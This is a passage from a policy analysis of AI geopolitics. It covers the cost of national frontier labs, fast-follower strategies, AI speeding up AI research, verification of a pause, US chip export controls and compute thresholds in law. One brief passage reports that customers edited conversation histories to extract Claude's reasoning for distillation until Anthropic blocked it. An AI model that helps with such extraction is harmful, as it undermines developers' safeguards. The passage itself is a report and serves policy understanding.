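The figure for 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the later ones follow the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues measured. But these prices cover only one run and one cluster. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of R&D compute. At those shares, a developer that pays for the projected runs of 2026 to 2028 would spend $46 billion to $109 billion on R&D compute. Another year at the same growth rate would bring the total to between $115 billion and $272 billion, and the upper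 end is not far below what Leicht budgets for chips. Most of the gap between the hopeful estimate and the discouraging one therefore comes from whether the estimate covers only the model or the whole laboratory that makes it.

Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that staying at the frontier takes continuous research and significantly more investment, but their case that the hardware is within reach is weaker than it looks. It rests largely on five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If the chips at all five were Blackwell-class and worked on one job, a 100-day run would reach about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. On the fivefold trend, the frontier passed that level in October 2026. Europe opened its tender only that July, and at European building speeds most of the sites would open in 2029 or 2030. The sites would also be in several countries, which makes it hard to pretrain one model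 on all of them. The OECD essay points to French and British work on training across separate sites, but that work is far from frontier scale.

The memo and the essay both argue that clever design can replace some of the spending, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as proof. Both companies did spend much less, but on the latest measurements available for each, DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leaders and Mistral more than a year behind. They are evidence that a coalition could build a near-frontier model cheaply, but the memo claims it could build a frontier one.

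The claim about researchers has a similar weakness. Of the 100 most-cited AI scientists, 87 come from or now work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes those who left for California years ago. According to the memo, good salaries and a public mission could bring many of them home. That may be true for some, but a state would be competing with employers who pay in shares that have risen enormously.

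In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj, a critic of Leicht, proposes that before building a laboratory, the same countries pool their bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands' lithography machines and South Korea's memory, and use them to bargain for access to American models. If the coalition holds, it saves $500 billion. If Washington breaks it up by dealing with its members one at a time, the governments learn, before paying for a four-year project, that they could not have kept one together.

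### Would a fast follower be enough?

Many governments would prefer the cheaper goal of a national developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht thinks this fails exactly when a country needs it. If Washington restricts the best models to its own agencies and a few trusted customers, a follower can no longer distil those models or even see what they do, and an older model is little help against a rival who has the newest. If the best models stay on sale, the country can buy something better than its own follower could make.

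In the interview he adds that people use the name for two different businesses. A company that does all its own research but stays four months behind the leader will pay almost as much and never have the best product to sell. A company that copies will pay less, but only while it can see what the leading developers are doing. It also needs AI models that are good at programming to keep up, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

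Abecassis and colleagues also reject a strategy of following the leader, for partly different reasons. They expect security agencies to stop open-weight releases once the models become dangerous enough, which would deprive followers of a cheap starting point. Licences can also forbid the uses a state cares about most. Meta's Llama licence, for example, forbids most military applications. A country that runs its whole economy on older models also loses some output every year, while the leader reinvests its profits.

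The best contrary evidence comes from China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American laboratories. Hiding the frontier would therefore double their lag but not stop them from building models. A model 13.5 months old is worth 26 per cent as much as the newest one if the value of AI doubles every seven months, and 46 per cent if it doubles every twelve. That is a large loss, but a country with no model of its own and no access to anyone else's would have nothing. The estimate is for an industry with many experienced researchers and strong domestic competition, so a new European company would probably fall further behind.

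Leicht's argument also leaves out the cases between full access and none. The American restrictions of June 2026 were temporary, and a later government might cut off only some customers. During such an interruption, a country could keep its hospitals and ministries running on an older domestic model. But a downloaded model could do this too, and Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost almost nothing to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for a national developer to reproduce one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend holding open-weight models as a hedge, and find them both more capable and more exposed to political decisions than people assume. China could stop publishing weights, and the United States could press its allies not to use them. A domestic developer that follows the frontier protects against both, since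 its owners decide when to train the next version.

The US government might object even to a follower model. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, suggested presenting it as a way to ensure that the world's best open model is not Chinese, but Leicht doubted this would work. An open model four months behind the frontier would give terrorists and hostile states every dangerous ability of frontier models after that delay. It would also leave American companies only four months to sell each new model before a free competitor appeared. These objections apply to publishing the weights, but a state could instead keep them private and use the model in its own services.

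Leicht is right that a follower can't protect a country from a hostile power whose lead decides wars or markets. His other claim, that a country with access has no use for a follower, is too strong, because governments have to choose before they know whether access will last. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. Even at five times that, a follower would cost less than 1 per cent of Leicht's yearly budget, and insurance at that price can be worth buying even if it covers only the milder cases. Leicht would encourage such companies through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to treating them as the answer to the worst case.

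### When to build, buy access or hold a bottleneck

The right choice depends on how AI develops, which no government can know in advance. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reduces this uncertainty to two variables, which together give four scenarios. The variables are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. The last column of the table draws on the costs and arguments above and is not Carnegie's advice.

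| Progress | Frontier premium | Scenario | What looks best for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Use cheap models and spend the money on putting them to work |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | The same, but with quick changes to laws and industries, and enough chips to run the models |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Bargain for the top tier; a joint project to build has its best chance |
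| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Hold something the leader needs |

Building makes little sense when the premium is small, since anyone can have nearly the same capability for a tiny fraction of $500 billion. When the premium is large, whether a project can succeed depends on how fast the frontier moves. If it moves slowly, data centres that take three years to build will still be useful when they open, and the coalition has time to learn from its failures. If it moves fast, the coalition most needs an independent model, but a fixed budget also falls behind soonest. Leicht wrote his plan for this last case, in which its 3 million chips are least likely to be enough.

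Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe that world in the most detail. In it, a few American companies block distillation and keep their methods secret, export controls preserve the American lead in chips, and security agencies press for tighter limits on who may use the strongest systems. If a country makes an essential part of the supply chain, cutting off its access would then harm the United States too. They argue that such a position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that most threaten middle powers.

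The Netherlands has the strongest bottleneck in ASML, but guywj argues that this gave it almost no influence in the negotiations over export controls. Instead, it attracted more American pressure, because the United States could threaten harm in other areas, such as defence and trade. A group of countries that together controlled lithography, memory and chip-making materials would be harder to intimidate, but the United States may try to prevent one from forming. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which warns members of an American-led supply-chain pact against joining "duplicative initiatives". It is unclear whether the letter was sent.

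A coalition would also have to decide what to ask for, because it can't use the same threat to win two concessions. Leicht would use the bottlenecks to keep Nvidia's chips flowing to the joint laboratory, and admits that the coalition could then no longer use them to secure access to American models. Brookings advises against threats altogether. It recommends that middle powers make their mutual dependence with the United States more visible and concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence. Buyers in these fields care who controls the system and which country's law applies to it, so a supplier with a slightly weaker model can still win contracts.

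Countries that don't control a bottleneck can try to offer electricity and land in exchange for access to frontier models. For now, Leicht prefers this to his own $500 billion plan. The country hosts an American developer's data centre, the developer or its partners pay for it, and the developer promises to offer its models there whenever it sells them in the United States. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that heavy use of a company's models and large shareholdings in it would also make it more expensive for the company to cut the country off.

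Leicht recommends signing such contracts with the companies rather than the American government, because a government can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. Britain's technology agreement with Washington ran into American demands about food standards, and OpenAI then backed away from a planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A contract gives the company a reason to lobby for its host country, but doesn't protect that country if Washington withdraws a model on security grounds, and Leicht recommends it only as insurance against losing ordinary commercial access.

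The bargain also depends on speed. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, so a state may need decades to create a new bottleneck, while a data centre takes a few years to build. Leicht thinks a developer would be interested in a large site that opens within 18 to 24 months. By Carnegie's estimates of construction times, the Emirates can meet that schedule if the conflict with Iran doesn't delay them, but Britain and Germany can't.

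## Would AI that does AI research widen the gap?

A country that starts a frontier project today has to match the frontier as it will be in two or more years, and the costs and timetables above assume that the frontier will keep moving at about its recent pace. That assumption may be wrong, because AI now does a growing share of the research that produces new models. If the best models speed up research and their owner keeps them to itself, the owner could develop better models faster than its rivals, use those models to speed up its research further, and widen its lead every year.

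The argument needs five things to be true:

1. AI speeds up the whole process of building better models, including choosing and testing ideas as well as writing code.
2. The newest model speeds it up noticeably more than one that is a few months older.
3. The leader keeps its best models, or what they discover, from its rivals for long enough to matter.
4. The rivals don't learn correspondingly faster when there is more to learn.
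5. Shortages of chips, data or human judgement don't cancel the gain.

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that its models help build their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

### When a gap stops growing

Gan splits a follower's speed into its own research, a, and what it learns from the leader. Learning closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap G each month, so the follower moves at a + δG. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap changes each month by

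v − a − δG

A wide gap gives the follower a lot to learn, so the gap shrinks. A narrow gap gives it little, so the gap grows. It stops changing when the expression equals zero, which happens at

G* = (v − a) / δ

From then on the follower moves as fast as the leader and stays G*/v months behind.

As an invented example, suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month, the follower gains 0.75 from its own research, and learning closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap then settles at (1.25 − 0.75)/0.1 = 5 points, or 4 months at the leader's pace.

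| What changes | Steady gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 points | 4 months | 5 months |
| The leader moves twice as fast | 17.5 points | 7 months | 12 months |
| Learning closes half as much of the gap | 10 points | 8 months | 10 months |
| Both of these | 35 points | 14 months | 24 months |
| Leader and follower both do research twice as fast | 10 points | 4 months | 5 months |

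Doubling the leader's speed more than triples the gap but adds only three months to the lag, because the leader covers each point in half the time. The lag would never exceed 1/δ, or 10 months, however fast the leader became. Secrecy raises that limit by slowing followers' learning, so it does more than speed to keep them months behind. Withholding models for three months also adds three months directly to the steady lag, because followers can learn only from what the leader had three months earlier.

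The lag determines how long defenders have to prepare. But in a direct contest between two systems, the gap in points matters more, and a faster leader widens that gap most.

The weakest assumption is that a follower can absorb a tenth of any gap, however wide. New knowledge takes time to use. If the follower can learn at most 1 point a month, its top speed is 1.75 points a month, and the gap with a leader moving at 2.5 points a month grows by 0.75 points every month indefinitely.

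### Gan's calibration

Gan's full model lets both sides speed up. It starts when the leader has an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends when the leader has one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and over this period better AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from start to end and covers the second half of the distance in the last three months.

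The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures hold only if learning closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If both had equally good models at the same date, the follower's own research would run at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace.

If we run Gan's equations forward for a full-speed race, the gap grows about elevenfold, from 6 to roughly 65 per cent of the whole distance, while the lag shrinks from six months to about five. When the leader finishes, the follower has covered only about a third of the distance. The lag would be similar to that of today's Chinese models, but the difference in what the two sides could do would be much larger than it is now.

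These numbers come from a scenario whose inputs are mostly assumptions. In his simpler constant-speed formula, the share from learning is 94 per cent if the starting lag is four months instead of six, and 58 per cent if it is eight.

### How long could a pause last?

Gan uses the model to study an agreement in which two countries stop improving their AI models. Because chips keep accumulating, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the agreement to 8.6 months a year later. Inspectors would have to find the cheating within that time, while the other country can still respond.

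Two conditions must hold. Monitoring has to be intense enough to make cheating unattractive, and cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race:

ξ / w ≤ m ≤ gain from cooperating / cost of monitoring

Here m is the rate at which inspectors would discover cheating, and ξ measures how tempting cheating is. Gan sets ξ at 0.383, the gain at 1.5 and the cost at 27, so w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that minimum after 18.9 months, and from then on at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

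| Case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The model stops applying at 31.8 months, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. The last row means that near-equals would find a pause hardest to keep, because a follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. An agreement becomes possible again if monitoring costs half as much.

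The exact figures in months are not very reliable, because Gan had no evidence for the values he assumed governments place on winning and surviving. His standard for deterrence is also low, since the monitoring it requires at the start of the pause would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. The direction of the result is more reliable, because a frozen capability gap gives less and less warning as long as chips keep accumulating.

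### Is AI already speeding up research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction in over 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The percentages measure who does the work, so they don't show how much faster it gets done.

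METR, the group that measures time horizons, tried to estimate the speed of progress by studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as a 1.9-fold speedup since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

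Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz). METR's figure is therefore only a little higher than Anthropic's.

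The figure also varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One possible reason for the drop is that Anthropic moved from behind its rivals into the lead over this period, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier does. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

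The secrecy supports part of the argument. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted, and Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

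Employees using the strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress has only doubled, partly because the 1.9-fold estimate averages over a year of weaker models and people tend to overrate such gains. But work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the total. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

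If AI makes half of the research work 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, the research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not more than double the overall speed. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Both can be true if AI takes over more of the remaining work, including code review.

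### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Doubling the speed of research once moves the gap to a new steady level. The leader could keep pulling away if each improvement made the next one come faster, even with no extra staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive when this happens. Better algorithms produce better models, which help find still better algorithms, but each discovery can also make the next one harder. The process sustains itself if

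r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. The rise in research effort from using a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index is e, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. With c at 6.5, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

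Cunningham and colleagues estimate e at about 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model on sale when coding agents first appeared. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent a point. The engineers probably overstated their gain, so the true figure may be lower.

On these numbers the acceleration does not yet sustain itself, but the result depends on how fast efficiency grows. At 10-fold a year, Cunningham and colleagues' highest estimate, the threshold drops to about 7.3 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But tenfold growth would also imply that index scores rise faster than Epoch AI has measured, so the inputs may be inconsistent. The newest survey is also inconclusive. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity with the latest internal model as with Claude Mythos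 5 a few months earlier. That would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scored less than five points higher, and five points is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. But productivity gains on people's own tasks overstate the gain in total research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments.

### What could keep followers close

Research usually gets harder as a field advances. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that software that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. Progress also slows when AI improves only one of two necessary steps. If each step takes half the compute and AI cuts one to a tenth, the total falls only to 55 per cent of what it was. Followers could then narrow the gap while the leader works on the other, harder step. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can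 accelerate even when each improvement takes more work, if enough additional work gets done. Tens of thousands of agents may be able to do that work.

A shortage of compute would also hold back the leader. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that run agents can't test the agents' ideas at the same time. But the shortage may hurt followers more, because they have fewer chips for both tasks.

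Followers can use agents too, by renting them or downloading open weights. If research effort rises by 9 per cent for each point a model improves, a leader whose model is 5 points better gets about 1.5 times as much research effort from the same staff and chips. That is a much smaller advantage than it would have over a company without AI. If the best model available to followers were a year, or 14 points, behind, the leader would get 3.3 times as much. Renting agents therefore helps followers most when leaders sell their newest models promptly and let rivals use them for AI research.

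A follower that stole the leader's weights could use the leader's AI to do research. In the example where the leader moves twice as fast, theft would cut the gap from 17.5 points to zero, but the gap would grow back to about 8 points after six months and 12 after a year. It would grow back more slowly if the follower used the stolen model to speed up its research.

Publishing research would do the most to keep the gap from widening. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that no laboratory could get ahead if every laboratory published its findings immediately. But the leading companies are publishing less.

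### What would tell the two cases apart

So far the public record doesn't clearly show the leaders pulling further ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. But measurements of the lag in months have both risen and fallen, and most of them predate the models that METR studied.

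Measuring the gap in months can mislead just after a speed-up. The table uses the same invented example to compare two cases, one in which only the leader suddenly doubles its speed and one in which both sides double the speed of their own research.

| Months after the speed-up | Only the leader speeds up | Both speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points, 4.0 months | 5 points, 4.0 months |
| 3 | 8.2 points, 3.6 months | 6.3 points, 2.5 months |
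| 6 | 10.6 points, 4.3 months | 7.3 points, 2.9 months |
| 12 | 13.7 points, 5.5 months | 8.5 points, 3.4 months |
| 24 | 16.4 points, 6.5 months | 9.5 points, 3.8 months |

In both cases the lag falls at first, so tracking only months would suggest that followers were gaining even as the leader pulled away. The gap in points after a year better distinguishes the two cases. If it has nearly tripled, the leader has sped up alone, and if it has less than doubled, the followers have kept pace. The two outcomes differ by about 5 points, and a single model's score can be uncertain by that much, so the comparison needs several models from each side.

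A measure of the gap also has to include models that companies haven't released, or it will miss the advantage it is meant to detect. Governments and researchers have no regular access to those models' scores. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose, and warns that this may make an extreme acceleration hard to detect or to rule out in advance. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its speed, but followers would have to publish the same figures before anyone could compare the two.

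## Can governments slow the spread or prepare for it?

Governments can try to delay the spread of AI, and can use whatever delay exists to prepare for it. Followers are now four to eight months behind the leaders on most tests, so a policy that added six months would roughly double the time to prepare. The main attempt at delay so far has been American controls on chip sales.

### How the chip controls work

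An export control makes it illegal to send listed goods to certain places or buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list and issues the licences. Its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan can't supply a Chinese buyer with a chip that Nvidia may not sell in China.

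BIS judges chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The first rules, in October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800 with slower connections and sold it in China, where DeepSeek used it to train V3. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the rules to cover such chips.

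The most ambitious version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It put the United States and 18 close allies in one tier, rivals such as China and Russia in another, and most other countries in between, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) explains. Cutting ties with Chinese suppliers would make it easier for companies in the middle tier to get chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

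In January 2026 BIS created a legal way to export some chips to China. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit a supplier's shipments of a product to China to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If US customers bought a million H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s, China could buy up to 500,000. That would add about half to the roughly one million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

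Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing power to China. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

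It tried to end this practice with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The 2026 rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

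Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 35 per cent utilisation, they could complete the final training run of Kimi K2.5 in a little over eight months. So a small follower can still train below the limit, though slowly. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, but a company could spread its experiments over several unlinked ones.

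The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it lacked this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already banned such rentals.

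### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to count the chips that get past export controls. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $35,000 per installed chip, that would pay for about 340,000 chips, but nobody has shown publicly how many of them reached China.

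Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling them in. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If a quarter comes from abroad, renting adds a third to the capacity Chinese companies have at home. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips in another country.

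China also makes its own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly reaches 60 per cent of an H100's performance in inference, and Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That output would equal at most about 120,000 H100s, roughly as many chips as smugglers probably brought into China in 2024. Kessler had an interest in showing the controls worked, and Huawei's output has probably grown since.

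Supporters of the controls point to this shortage. Chip companies often argue that China will fill any order Americans refuse. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, told 80,000 Hours that this argument was "totally disconnected from the reality" of what China can make. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

Critics argue that the controls push China to become self-sufficient. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that China launched a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024. It expects China will probably make competitive AI chips in large numbers one day and could then sell whole data centres around the world, so the controls only delay this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States.

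China's drive for its own chips predates the controls, however. The 2024 fund was the third in a series that started in 2014, eight years before the first rules on AI chips. The argument is stronger about demand. A Chinese AI company that can't get Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's, and its orders help Huawei pay for better ones. Legal H200 sales would take away some of those orders but would also give Chinese developers more compute immediately.

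The controls can't stop a follower from training one near-frontier model. Kimi K2.5's final run would have needed about 1,900 H100s for 100 days, or 0.2 per cent of the chips that Chinese companies own. A chip shortage does limit how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve. If AI agents take over more of the research, a shortage will also limit how many agents a developer can run, and the controls could then matter more than they have so far. Toner told Wiblin that there has been little agreement on what the controls are for. They have largely kept China short of computing power, but they haven't kept it from building models close to the frontier.

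### Measures against distillation and open weights

Most of the defence against distillation has come from the AI companies themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from editing a conversation's history, which some had done to extract Claude's reasoning. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies for distillation, but by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for doing it. Z.ai was already on the list and still released GLM-5.3. The listing limits what Americans may sell to Z.ai but doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models.

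The American government has also tried to control access to models directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The measure was meant to keep hacking tools from attackers, but it also took them away from defenders.

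Nobody can switch off a published model in this way. The Trump administration has considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A joint report by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) recommends building American alternatives and keeping better track of which models companies run. It compares Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

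These proposals could reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but they would do little against misuse, since a hacker doesn't have to disclose anything. China's government could do more, because it has authority over the companies that publish the weights. According to the congressional report, the government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

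### Why thresholds on training compute erode

A law on frontier AI has to state which models it covers. Many lawmakers have used training compute to decide this, because a developer can calculate it before training the model.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models presumed to pose systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In force; the European Commission can also designate models below it |
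| California's SB 53, frontier models | 10^26 FLOP; the strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year | In force |
| American export control on the weights of closed models | 10^26 FLOP | Repealed without ever being enforced |

The last row was part of the diffusion rule, and its threshold comes from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

These thresholds stay the same while the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take

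10^26 / a^t

| Yearly fall | Compute needed after three years | Time until it drops below the EU's line |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 months |

Some capable models already fall below the training compute thresholds that governments have set. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek V3 later outperformed it using about a third of that threshold. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 and also falls below the EU's threshold. GPT-5 itself falls below California's threshold if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is right.

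Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes a government's goal of watching the most advanced systems, whatever they can do, from that of restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A single compute threshold cannot serve both goals. It has to rise about fivefold a year to follow the frontier, but fall at least threefold a year to keep covering a fixed ability. Over three years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to about 1.25 × 10^28 for the first goal and fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 or lower for the second.

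Lowering the threshold every year would cover more and more developers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

One remedy is to base the law on what a model can do in tests. Such a threshold doesn't weaken over time, but nobody knows whether a model crosses it until the model exists. Testers may also miss abilities, and someone has to test every new model, including modified copies of old ones. Another remedy is to cover every developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI. This fits how laboratories work, because most of their R&D compute goes into work other than final training runs. An auditor can also check spending.

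But a spending or revenue threshold misses companies that follow the frontier cheaply. Z.ai's revenue is well below California's limit, yet it released the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Spending is a good way to find the companies at the frontier, but governments need tests to find dangerous abilities. Even with good tests, a government only learns that an ability has spread, and it still has to be ready to deal with the consequences.

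### Using the delay to prepare

Toner calls the period before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer", because people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had argued that governments should adapt to AI as well as limit what it can do. Toner goes further, arguing that trying to stop the spread for good would fail and require intrusive surveillance.

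Nuclear controls show how much effort a serious attempt to slow the spread of AI would take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, all to control a weapon that depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Once someone has published an AI model, there is no equivalent scarce material to control. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes that when a model runs on local hardware, its developer can no longer detect misuse or enforce safeguards.

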